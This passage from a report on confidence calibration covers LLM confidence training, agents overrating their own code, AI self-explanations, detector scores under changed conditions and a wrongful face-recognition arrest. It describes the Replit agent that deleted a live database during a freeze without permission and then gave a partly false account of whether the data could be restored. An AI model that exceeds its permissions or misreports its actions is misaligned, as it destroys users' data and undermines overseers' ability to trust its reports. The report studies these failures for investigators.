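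A model's stated confidence can become less well calibrated as its answers become more accurate. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The CALIBER method also made the model state its confidence before and after reasoning, and rewarded accurate confidence figures. The table gives the calibration error of the confidence stated last.

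| Test and model size | Before this training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| Mathematics, 30B | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA science questions, 7B | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| GPQA science questions, 30B | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA general knowledge, 7B | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA general knowledge, 30B | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |

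On GPQA, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the larger model's accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%, but left its stated confidence nearly useless. The table gives its error as 0.400, and a model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 0.401. CALIBER's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 58.0%. The mathematics figures may make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. The other two tests do not have this problem.

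CALIBER trains a model's confidence before and after reasoning toward different targets. The target before reasoning is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed. The target after reasoning is 1 if this particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight attempts succeed, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight, and the target after reasoning is 1 for six of them and 0 for two. An investigator who finds "confidence: 0.75" therefore needs to know where in the response the model generated it. In tests on unfamiliar kinds of questions, reasoning on average raised the smaller model's confidence by only 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by only 3.6 when it was wrong.

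A score can have a low calibration error and still not be useful evidence about a single answer. A simplified version of a rival method had a calibration error of 0.023 on the mathematics test with the larger model, almost as low as CALIBER's. But when Finlay and colleagues compared its confidence in right and wrong answers, the right answer ranked higher only 51% of the time, compared with 80% for CALIBER. At the extreme, a model that is right 83% of the time and always states 83% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its stated confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every answer, so it cannot help show whether the answer that led to an incident was wrong.

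Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in three other reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they stated high confidence for wrong answers too. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for accurate confidence lowered its calibration error but did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The slope formula above explains why, since the model almost never stated low confidence and so had few chances to be rewarded for it. Extra training on examples with a wide range of confidence levels improved the results.

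"95% sure" can be much stronger evidence from one model than from another. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that made a model express low confidence in most of its errors. A high figure from that model would be stronger evidence that an answer is correct than the same figure from the model before training.

### Accounts a model gives after the incident

People often ask an AI agent what went wrong, and its reply can read like a confession. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an account, quoted by Tom's Hardware, in which it had "panicked" and run commands without permission.

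| The agent's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent deleted production data |
| It had broken an instruction to wait for approval | Lemkin posted the conversation, and the instructions in it can be checked against the commands |
| A rollback could not restore the data | Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses |
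| It had panicked when queries came back empty | A command log could confirm the empty results, but not the panic |

The account was right about the deletion but wrong about the rollback, and Lemkin could not have told from its wording which part was true. The model may have claimed to panic only because people often explain such mistakes that way in the writing it learned from. Investigators can use the mention of empty queries as a lead, since the log should show whether those queries happened.

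An agent's rating of its own work is also weak evidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three models, all since superseded. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that each finished solution worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
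| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Depending on the model, a working solution got a higher estimate than a failed one 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The wording of the request could change the rating drastically. The reviewing agent gave one failed solution an 85% chance of success when asked to check it, but 25% when asked to look for bugs, which turned up a real flaw. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, asking for bugs lowered the estimates by about the same amount for working and failed solutions, so on average it made that model more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. An investigator who asks "Why did you fail?" after an incident has already told the agent that it failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model trained to please users might give explanations that it predicts they will find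 satisfying.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model can report its earlier internal state at all. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the activation pattern for a chosen concept to a model's internal processing and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and almost never reported one when nothing had been added. In those conditions, a report was strong evidence that a concept had been added, but a denial was very weak evidence that none had been. The likelihood ratio for a denial was about 0.8 because the models missed most of the added concepts.

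In another experiment, which is closer to an investigator's problem, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the earlier text, the model tended to accept the word as intended and could invent a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore drew on its earlier internal state, but its explanation was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

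That kind of access is possible only if the same model processes the same conversation again. If an investigator pastes a summary into a new chat, or if the provider has updated the model, the reply can draw only on the text and on what the model has learned. The reply is then an interpretation of the record, much like one a human reader could offer.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust self-explanations even under good conditions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and notes that they can vary from run to run. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found evidence that models trained to explain themselves use some privileged access to their own mechanisms. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests that a model can become good at a task before it can describe its own behaviour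 accurately. Early in training, one model's decisions correlated at 0.82 with the correct ones, but its descriptions of its behaviour correlated at only 0.25 with what it did. Later in training the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Evidence that one model can explain itself is therefore not evidence that the agent in an incident could.

Investigators who still have the agent can measure how strongly its account supports the claim that the queries came back empty. They could replay the conversation many times, leaving the empty query results in some runs and editing them out of others, and ask the agent each time why it deleted the database. If, hypothetically, it blamed empty queries in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, its account would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 for that claim. The command log could show directly whether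 the queries came back empty.

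## Why calibration can fail in the conditions of the incident

Calibration describes a set of cases, so a detector's confidence scores can be calibrated over a whole year and still be badly wrong on winter evenings. An investigator therefore has to ask which of the calibration cases the incident resembles.

### The same score by day and at night

The school's figures in this section are again invented. Suppose the calibration set for the school's detector includes 600 alarms with a score of 0.90. Half the people seen by day in the set were armed, as were half of those seen at night.

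| Time | Alarms scored 0.90 | Weapon present | Share right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 490 | 98% | 49 |
| Night | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1 |
| All | 600 | 540 | 90% | 9 |

There are five day alarms for every night alarm, so the overall rate is (5 × 0.98 + 0.50)/6 = 0.90. The vendor could truthfully tell a court that the detector is calibrated at this score. But if the incident happened at 9 p.m., the relevant figure is 50%. That is odds of 1 to 1, the same as the set's prior odds, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a score of 0.90 at night is no evidence of a weapon. By day the likelihood ratio is 49, so the overall ratio of 9 would understate the evidence by a factor of more than five.

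Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated model assigns a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. Yet cancer could affect everyone in one half of the group and only 20% of the other half. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the resulting error, called the grouping loss, in widely used image and language networks, notably when conditions changed. They warn that people often mistake a calibrated score for the true probability in an individual case, though in general nobody can guarantee that the two match.

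### How an average hides the gap

Vendors and researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE), the measure used in the robot study described earlier. If an analyst sorts the cases by score into *M* groups, called bins, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share that were right and conf is the average score. The 600 alarms all fall into one bin, where both acc and conf are 0.90, so the ECE is 0. The ECE is 0.08 for the day alarms alone and 0.40 for the night alarms alone. The detector's scores are too low by day and too high at night, and the two errors cancel when the alarms are combined.

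The choice of bins also affects the ECE. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, reports an average ECE of 0.069 with bins of equal width and 0.076 with bins containing equal numbers of cases. It warns that ECE alone understates the worst miscalibration. An analyst can measure that by reporting the bin with the largest gap, but even this would not show the gap for the night alarms, because they share a bin with the day alarms.

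A better check for this problem is maxECE, which *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) defines as the highest ECE of any subgroup. For the school's alarms, maxECE would be 0.40. However, the analyst has to choose the subgroups, and can calculate maxECE only if someone recorded whether each image was taken during the day or at night.

Offsetting errors also occur in real models. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for them in 12 language models on four sets of questions, without defining the subgroups in advance. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, the calibration error in the worst subgroup exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. Those subgroups contained 41% of the test examples on average.

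Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited a score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They used synthetic data based on the original records and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction, 1.35 conditions, nearly matched the average outcome of 1.36. But predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for the sickest third of the records and 0.19 to 0.72 too high for four healthier groups.

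### How narrow the comparison should be

If night alarms are a better comparison than all alarms, alarms on rainy nights may be better still. Every incident belongs to many such groups, or reference classes, and the share of correct alarms can differ in each. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem. Narrower classes are usually more relevant but contain fewer cases:

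| Reference class | Alarms scored 0.90 | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| Night | 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Night, raining | 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Night, raining, long dark object | 1 | 0% | 0% to 79% |

The intervals use the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual formula. The data show that night differs from day, but they cannot show whether rain matters. The narrowest class contains only the incident, which is the case in dispute.

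Calibrating a model separately for each group can fail when some groups are small. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) describes models that output a set of possible answers, meant to include the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for everybody, one model's sets included the right answer between 86.7% and 92.3% of the time across 12 groups defined by race and education. Separate thresholds for each group, which were meant to reduce these differences, made them larger for this model because a few unusual cases skewed the thresholds for small groups.

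As a compromise, an investigator could use the results from a small group to adjust the estimate from a larger one. For example, the investigator could treat the night rate of 50% as if it came from 20 alarms, 10 of them correct, then add the 10 alarms from rainy nights, 4 of them correct. The combined estimate is 14 out of 30, or 47%. The weight of 20 is a judgment, so the investigator should report how the estimate changes with other weights.

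Modenesi and colleagues instead set a minimum. They test a group only if it has at least 100 cases and the model's predictions imply at least 10 events and 10 non-events. They report smaller groups as untested rather than merging them to get a result. They also find the groups in one set of data and test them in another, since a group may look poorly calibrated in the first set by chance. After an incident, each side has a motive to search for the group that suits it. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the conditions that define a group before they see how often the alarms were right.

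### Three ways in which conditions can change

Distribution shift can involve the base rate, the inputs or the relation between inputs and labels. Investigators need different data to correct for each:

| What changes | Example at the school | What has to stay the same | Data needed for a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Weapons are much rarer at the door than in the calibration set | How armed people score and how unarmed people score | The base rate in both places |
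| Inputs | Evening events produce darker images | The chance that a given image shows a weapon | Unlabelled images from the new conditions, if the calibration set contains similar ones; otherwise labelled images |
| Relation between inputs and labels | Students carry stage pistols for a play | Nothing, if the labels are new | Labelled images from the new conditions |

An incident may involve all of them. A winter concert could bring a different crowd, darker images and a few stage props.

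#### A changed base rate

Let π be the share of armed people in the calibration set and π′ the share at the school. If armed people score the same way in both places, and unarmed people do too, a given score has the same likelihood ratio in both. Dividing out the calibration set's prior odds gives that ratio, as before, and multiplying it by the school's prior odds gives the corrected odds. With *s* for the calibrated probability in the calibration set and *s*′ for the probability at the school,

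$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For a day alarm with a score of 0.90, *s* is the measured 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1. Half the images in the calibration set showed an armed person, but the school's base rate is 1 in 10,000, so the corrected odds are 49 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.49%. This correction doesn't require labelled images from the school.

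Finding π′ is the difficult part. When weapons are this rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort an estimate based on how often the detector raises an alarm. With the earlier hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of entries that set off an alarm should be 0.90π′ + 0.01(1 − π′). If the false-alarm rate at this door is really 1.1%, about 1.11% of entries will set off an alarm, and solving for π′ will give 0.12%, twelve times the true base rate of 0.01%. It is safer to take a range of plausible base rates from searches and police records and report the result for each.

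Correcting the base rate can also leave other errors in place. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a model that predicts, partway through a task, whether an AI agent will succeed or fail. Correcting for the true base rate cut the overall calibration gap for predictions of failure from 0.106 to 0.042, but three of the subgroups still had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142.

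#### Changed inputs

Researchers call a change in inputs covariate shift if the chance that any given input has a particular label stays the same. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that such a change does not necessarily affect calibration. With *X* for the input, *Y* = 1 for "weapon" and *S* for the score, the relation between scores and outcomes survives if and only if, for every score *s*,

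$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid S=s\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid S=s\bigr]$$

For calibration to carry over to the new conditions, images that score 0.90 there must be as likely to show a weapon, on average, as images that scored 0.90 in the old conditions. The new images can look quite different from the old ones.

The condition preserves the relation between scores and actual frequencies even if that relation is inaccurate. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the input is a single number *x*, the score is 1 − 0.25*x*² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|*x*|. A score of 0.75 can come from *x* = −1 or *x* = 1, and the true probability is 0.5 in both cases. If the inputs change from mostly negative to mostly positive, a score of 0.75 still corresponds to a frequency of 0.5, so the score is too high by the same amount before and after the change.

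At the school, a new entrance where people approach from the left instead of the right might not affect calibration, if the detector handles mirror images equally well. Switching from day to night does affect it, because the share of correct alarms among images scored 0.90 falls from 98% to 50%. If the winter term brings equal numbers of day and night alarms at that score, 74% of them will be correct (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.50).

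That calculation is a simple form of importance weighting, which counts each calibration case more heavily if such cases are more common in the new conditions. It needs enough unlabelled images to estimate the new mix, but no new labels. The method is unstable when a kind of image is rare in the calibration set and common in use. If the set had contained one night alarm instead of 100, that image would have determined the estimate for the night, and if it had contained none, weighting could not have helped.

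### What experiments show about new conditions

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) showed that good calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. The researchers, from Google and DeepMind, applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths each to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections. Both accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on the original images and under mild distortion, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply under stronger distortion. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

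Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that on distorted images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection, calibration error rose steadily with the strength of the distortion for every method tested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images and found that by the fourth of five levels of simulated cloud, temperature scaling gave a worse ECE than no adjustment.

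Unfamiliar objects may be a bigger problem than bad images. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog", and then tested them on subtypes missing from the training data, such as new kinds of dog. On a test with 25 categories, one network's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Image distortions that reduced accuracy by as much lowered its confidence by 18.6 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for the unfamiliar subtypes. If the school's detector behaved similarly, it could more easily give a high but wrong score to a new design of umbrella than to a familiar one in a blurred image.

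Recalibrating that network on familiar subtypes reduced its ECE on unfamiliar ones only from 21.7% to 17.8%. The network's outputs also could not reliably identify unfamiliar images. On the three larger tests with bigger accuracy losses, a low-confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images flagged only 12% to 16% of unfamiliar ones. Calibration worsened less for categories with many subtypes in the training data, such as dogs, which had 117. An investigator could therefore ask the vendor how many kinds of umbrella were in the detector's training data. Starting from a network already trained on a larger set of classes also helped, but did not close the gap.

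Language models have the same weakness, though not on every new set of questions. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy, then tested it on other question sets. The table compares the model's results with two from the image tests.

| Study | Familiar test | New test | ECE on familiar test | ECE on new test |
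|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ARC-Easy | SciQ, science questions | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 6.5% | 25.4% |
| Su and colleagues | ImageNet, familiar subtypes | Unfamiliar subtypes | 2.5% | 21.7% |
| Su and colleagues | iNaturalist, familiar species | Unfamiliar species | 10.3% | 19.3% |

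The language model answered 92.4% of SciQ questions and 92.8% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, but only 72.1% of CommonsenseQA questions. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from about 99% to 97%, so the scores barely reflected that the new questions were harder for it.

A system can also still rank cases well when its scores no longer match the frequencies. *CRS-Bench* (2026) found this in medical-image models tested on corrupted images. For one model on the APTOS image set, corruption raised the ECE by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. On CheXpert, another set, the increase never exceeded 0.038. So even if a vendor shows that the detector still ranks weapons above umbrellas at night, that does not show that a score of 0.90 means the same at night as by day.

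Calibration improves most when it uses labelled data from the new conditions. Dong and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on digits from photographs of house numbers, where its ECE was 61.9%. Temperature scaling on the handwritten digits left the ECE at 61.3%. Their own method, which also uses unlabelled photographs, reduced it to 21.5%, and calibration with labelled photographs reduced it to 1.0%. After an incident, a modest set of labelled images from the same entrance and time of day could be more useful than a very large set from elsewhere.

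### When the same image calls for a different label

No correction based on unlabelled images can account for a change in the correct labels for images that look the same. If the drama club starts carrying realistic stage pistols through the entrance, the images may look exactly like images of real pistols, and the detector may give them the same scores, but most of the objects are now harmless. A change in the rules can have the same effect. If the school decides to treat pepper spray as a weapon, the correct label for images of pepper spray changes.

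Dong and colleagues call this label shift, but many other researchers use that term for a changed base rate. An investigator who reads that a method "handles label shift" therefore has to check which meaning the writer intended. Dong and colleagues' method does not cover changes in the relation between inputs and labels. To correct for such a change, somebody has to find the true labels for a sample of new cases, for instance by examining the objects in 50 bags.

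The relation also depends on who supplied the labels. People may disagree about whether a photograph of a pocketknife or a heavy tool shows a weapon. If 60 of 100 people say "weapon" and the calibration set records only the majority answer, calibration pushes the score towards 1, although 0.60 would better describe what people think. Neither figure is the chance that the object would count as a weapon under the school's rules, unless the labellers applied those rules.

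*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured the effect on two datasets that record disagreement between the people who labeled them. CIFAR-10H has labels from an average of 51 people for each photograph, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each question about how two sentences relate. Dogah adjusted each of nine model and dataset combinations twice, once to match the majority labels and once to match the full spread of answers. Dogah then compared the results using the Brier score, which here adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each label and the share of people who chose it.

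Adjusting to the majority gave a worse Brier score in all nine combinations. The difference was 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. The three largest differences came from sentence models that were right only 50% to 53% of the time, so better models may not show differences that large. Still, the results suggest that using majority labels does little harm when most people agree about what they see, but considerable harm when the category is open to dispute.

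### Testing a system under the conditions of the case

Forensic laboratories deal with mismatched conditions by testing the whole method on cases with known answers that resemble the current case. In a voice comparison, one recording might be a threatening call from a mobile phone on a noisy street, and the other a police interview. The laboratory would test its system on similar pairs of calls and interviews, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers. Results from quiet studio recordings could make the system look far more reliable than it is for this case. If the laboratory's existing tests cover these conditions, it can use them. Otherwise, it has to collect new recordings or decline to give a likelihood ratio.

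The same approach would work for the school's detector. Suppose that at 8:40 p.m. on a rainy night, the detector gave a student a score of 0.90. The student walked away, and nobody recovered the object. One witness says it was a pistol, and the student says it was a folding umbrella. The test has to measure how often pistols and folding umbrellas each get a score near 0.90 at that door on such a night.

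#### Which inputs to collect

Volunteers would walk through the entrance, some with disabled pistols and some with folded umbrellas, while investigators recorded the score for each pass. The school would have to be closed, the police informed and the alarm disconnected. The investigators should use several models of pistol and many kinds of umbrella, including the student's own if it is available. The volunteers' height, clothing and walking speed should vary as they do among real visitors. If the alternative were simply "unarmed", the test would also need phones, bottles and empty hands, in roughly the proportions seen at the door.

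Investigators should define "near 0.90" before the test, for instance as any score from 0.85 to 0.95, and should not adjust anything after seeing the results.

#### How many passes are enough

The precision of the likelihood ratio depends mainly on how many passes in each group score near 0.90, not on the total number of passes. If *k*₁ pistol passes and *k*₂ umbrella passes do, the standard error of the log-likelihood ratio is roughly

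$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_1}+\frac{1}{k_2}}$$

With 10 scores near 0.90 in each group, the 95% interval extends from the estimate divided by 2.4 to the estimate multiplied by 2.4. With 25 in each group, the factor is 1.7. If about 5% of passes score near 0.90, investigators would need about 500 passes with each object to get 25 such scores. If only 0.4% of umbrella passes score near 0.90, investigators would need more than 6,000 umbrella passes.

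Suppose 30 of 500 pistol passes and 25 of 500 umbrella passes score near 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 6% divided by 5%, or 1.2, with an interval from about 0.7 to 2.0. The score would then barely help settle the dispute between the witness and the student, even though it was well above the alarm threshold. If no umbrella pass had scored near 0.90, the investigators should report a lower limit for the ratio rather than treat it as infinite, because zero out of 500 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

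These figures assume that the passes are independent. Five hundred passes by one volunteer are not independent, because that person's height and way of holding an umbrella affect all of them. Successive video frames of one pass are nearly copies of each other. Modenesi and colleagues faced a similar problem with patients from the same hospital, so they required each group to include at least 15 hospitals, with none supplying more than 20% of the cases. Investigators could apply the same limits to volunteers as a rule of thumb, and count each pass once, however many frames it produced.

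#### What counts as a match

Before the test, investigators should write down which conditions have to match and how closely. The tolerances below are illustrative:

| Condition | What would count as a match |
|---|---|
| Camera | The same camera, position and settings |
| Software | The same model file, preprocessing and smoothing |
| Light | The brightness of the empty doorway within 10% of the incident image |
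| Weather | Rain, with wet clothing and a similar amount of water on the lens |
| Size of the object | Within 20% of its width in the incident image, in pixels |
| Pose | The same hand and a similar angle to the camera |

A pilot test can show which conditions affect the scores. If spraying water on the lens hardly changes the scores for either object, the investigators can include dry nights and collect more cases. If a small change in brightness shifts the scores a lot, a tolerance of 10% is too loose. These results are a better basis for choosing a reference class than the investigators' sense of which nights look alike.

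The incident image should also fall within the range of the test images. If the doorway was darker that night than in any of the passes, the test did not cover the incident, however many passes it included. An automatic novelty detector that raises no warning is weak reassurance, because Su and colleagues could identify few unfamiliar images from the outputs of the networks they tested.

Even in a test that closely matches the incident, volunteers may carry a pistol more openly than somebody trying to hide one. The test also cannot establish the prior odds, and the investigators need to account separately for the fact that the incident came to their attention because of the alarm. If the school has since replaced the camera or rebuilt the entrance, they may be unable to recreate the conditions. They should then report that nobody has tested the detector under the conditions of the incident,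 and not substitute the vendor's overall figure.

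## How searches, alarms and the choice of incident distort a score's meaning

A test at the school entrance can measure how often pistols and umbrellas score near 0.90, but it does not explain why investigators are looking at this score rather than one of the thousands of others the detector produced. A score may have come to their attention because it was the highest in a search, set off an alarm or turned out to be wrong. The figures in this section are invented unless they come from a named source.

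### The best match in a large search

Suppose police compare a picture of a culprit with a gallery of one million faces. The system reports a false hit for 1 in 100,000 people who are not the culprit. There is an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and if they are, the system finds them 90% of the time. An average search then produces about 10 false hits (1,000,000 × 0.00001) and 0.45 true ones (0.5 × 0.9), so about 4% of hits are right.

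Calculating with odds gives the same answer. A hit is 90,000 times more probable for the culprit than for somebody else (0.9/0.00001). Before the search, each person in the gallery had a 1 in 2 million chance of being the culprit, so after a hit the odds that the matched person is the culprit are about 1 to 22. A detective who multiplied 90,000 by the even odds that the culprit is somewhere in the gallery would overstate the result by a factor of two million, because those even odds apply to the million people in the gallery together, not to each of them.

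Police may look only at the highest-scoring candidate. That person is more likely to be the culprit than an average hit is, since true matches tend to score higher than false ones. But the top candidate can be the culprit in at most half of all searches, because in the other half the culprit is not in the gallery.

The top score also tends to be high when the culprit isn't in the gallery. If similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, two strangers score 93 or more less than once in a million comparisons. But in a gallery of a million strangers, the highest score reaches 93 in more than half of all searches. A "93% match" could therefore be a normal result even when the culprit isn't there to be found. The rest of the candidate list would help an investigator judge this. If the next two people scored 92 and 91, the top score barely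 stands out, but a next-highest score of 70 would make the gap harder to explain by chance.

### The dispute over DNA database searches

Forensic statisticians have argued since the 1990s about whether finding a DNA match through a database search weakens it as evidence. In 1992 the US National Research Council recommended that laboratories follow a database search by testing additional places on the DNA and present only those additional results at trial. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) recounts that in 1996 a second committee of the council recommended dividing the likelihood ratio by the number of profiles searched. The reasoning resembles the usual warning about running many tests, since a search of a million profiles has a million chances to produce a coincidental match.

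Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, argued that a single match from a search is slightly stronger evidence than a match with someone police already suspected, because the search has also ruled out everyone else in the database. They imagined a database of every person on earth. If exactly one profile matched, that person would certainly be the source, barring laboratory error. The opposing argument would make that match worthless, because a search of everyone was bound to find one. Stockmarr reached the opposite conclusion in 1999, also using likelihood ratios, according to *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy*. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, replied that both Stockmarr and the council were wrong.

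The two sides were using different hypothesis pairs. Balding and Donnelly asked whether this person was the source of the DNA, and the other calculation asks whether anyone in the database was. Take a database of 14 million people with an even chance that it includes the source, and a profile that matches one unrelated person in a billion. If everyone in the database is equally likely to be the source, a single match gives these results:

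| | This person is the source | Someone in the database is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 28 million | 1 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 billion | 71 |
| Posterior odds | 71 to 1 | 71 to 1 |

The first likelihood ratio is 2 billion and not 1 billion because the search excluded people who between them had half the prior probability. If *p* is the chance of a coincidental match, *N* the size of the database and *n* the number of people who could be the source, all equally likely beforehand, *Forensic Identification* (2012) gives the ratio as

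$$LR = \frac{1}{p}\times\frac{n-1}{n-N}$$

With 300 million possible sources and 14 million profiles, the search strengthens the match by only about 5%. If the database includes everyone, *n* equals *N* and the ratio is infinite, as in the example of the whole earth.

*DNA database matches* (2019) concludes that the mathematics is settled, because both routes lead to the same posterior odds, and that which ratio to report depends on the question and the circumstances of the search. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, still calls the controversy unresolved, but traces it to a difference between searches where coincidental matches are rare and searches where they are common. On average, the DNA search above would produce 0.014 false matches and the face search would produce 10.

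For a face search, this means an expert need not divide the likelihood ratio by the size of the gallery if the prior odds are those for one person picked from that gallery. If the expert reports only the ratio of 90,000, a jury may not realise how low those prior odds are. Balding and Donnelly also warned that the whole case against someone found through a search may be weak despite a strong match, because police may have no other evidence or the suspect may have a good alibi.

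### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, on a warrant accusing him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. Dillon sued on June 10, 2026, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) named the city, two officers and the sheriffs of Jacksonville and Pinellas County. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on July 13, drops the Pinellas sheriff. No ruling or settlement appears to have followed, so the account below consists of Dillon's allegations.

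The restaurant incident took place on November 2, 2023. The next day, an officer used a cell phone to photograph the surveillance footage displayed on a computer screen. In the photographs, the man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran these photographs, or others of similar quality, through a face-recognition search. The lead investigator's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, and the warrant application repeated this.

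The lawsuit alleges that the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored, or that the pictures were poor. If so, the investigator could not tell whether Dillon's score stood out. Poor pictures are also a form of distribution shift if the developers measured the system's accuracy on clear ones.

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) identifies the software as the statewide system that the Pinellas County sheriff operates. According to the amended complaint, that system, called FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At the invented false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of that many images would produce about 385 false hits. The real rate could be higher or lower, and measuring it would require searching with similarly poor pictures of people whose identities are known.

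After the search, the investigator telephoned Dillon, who denied involvement. He said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Neither of his vehicles appeared in licence-plate records from the Jacksonville area on the day of the incident or the days before and after. The restaurant's manager had described the culprit as a regular customer, which is hard to reconcile with Dillon living 300 miles away. The lawsuit alleges that the warrant application left out all of this.

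The agencies involved have not defended using the score as proof. Jacksonville Beach police said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to pursue a warrant. The department's policy called search results "strictly investigative leads". After Dillon sued, the Pinellas sheriff's office said that results from its system are never "matches" and that it was wrong to base an arrest solely on a result.

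### Why the lineup was not independent evidence

The warrant application also relied on a photo lineup. In January 2024, more than two months after the incident, an officer showed the manager photographs of Dillon and five other men. The manager chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been in the restaurant on the night of the incident, but was busy and had not seen or heard all of the man's dealings with the child.

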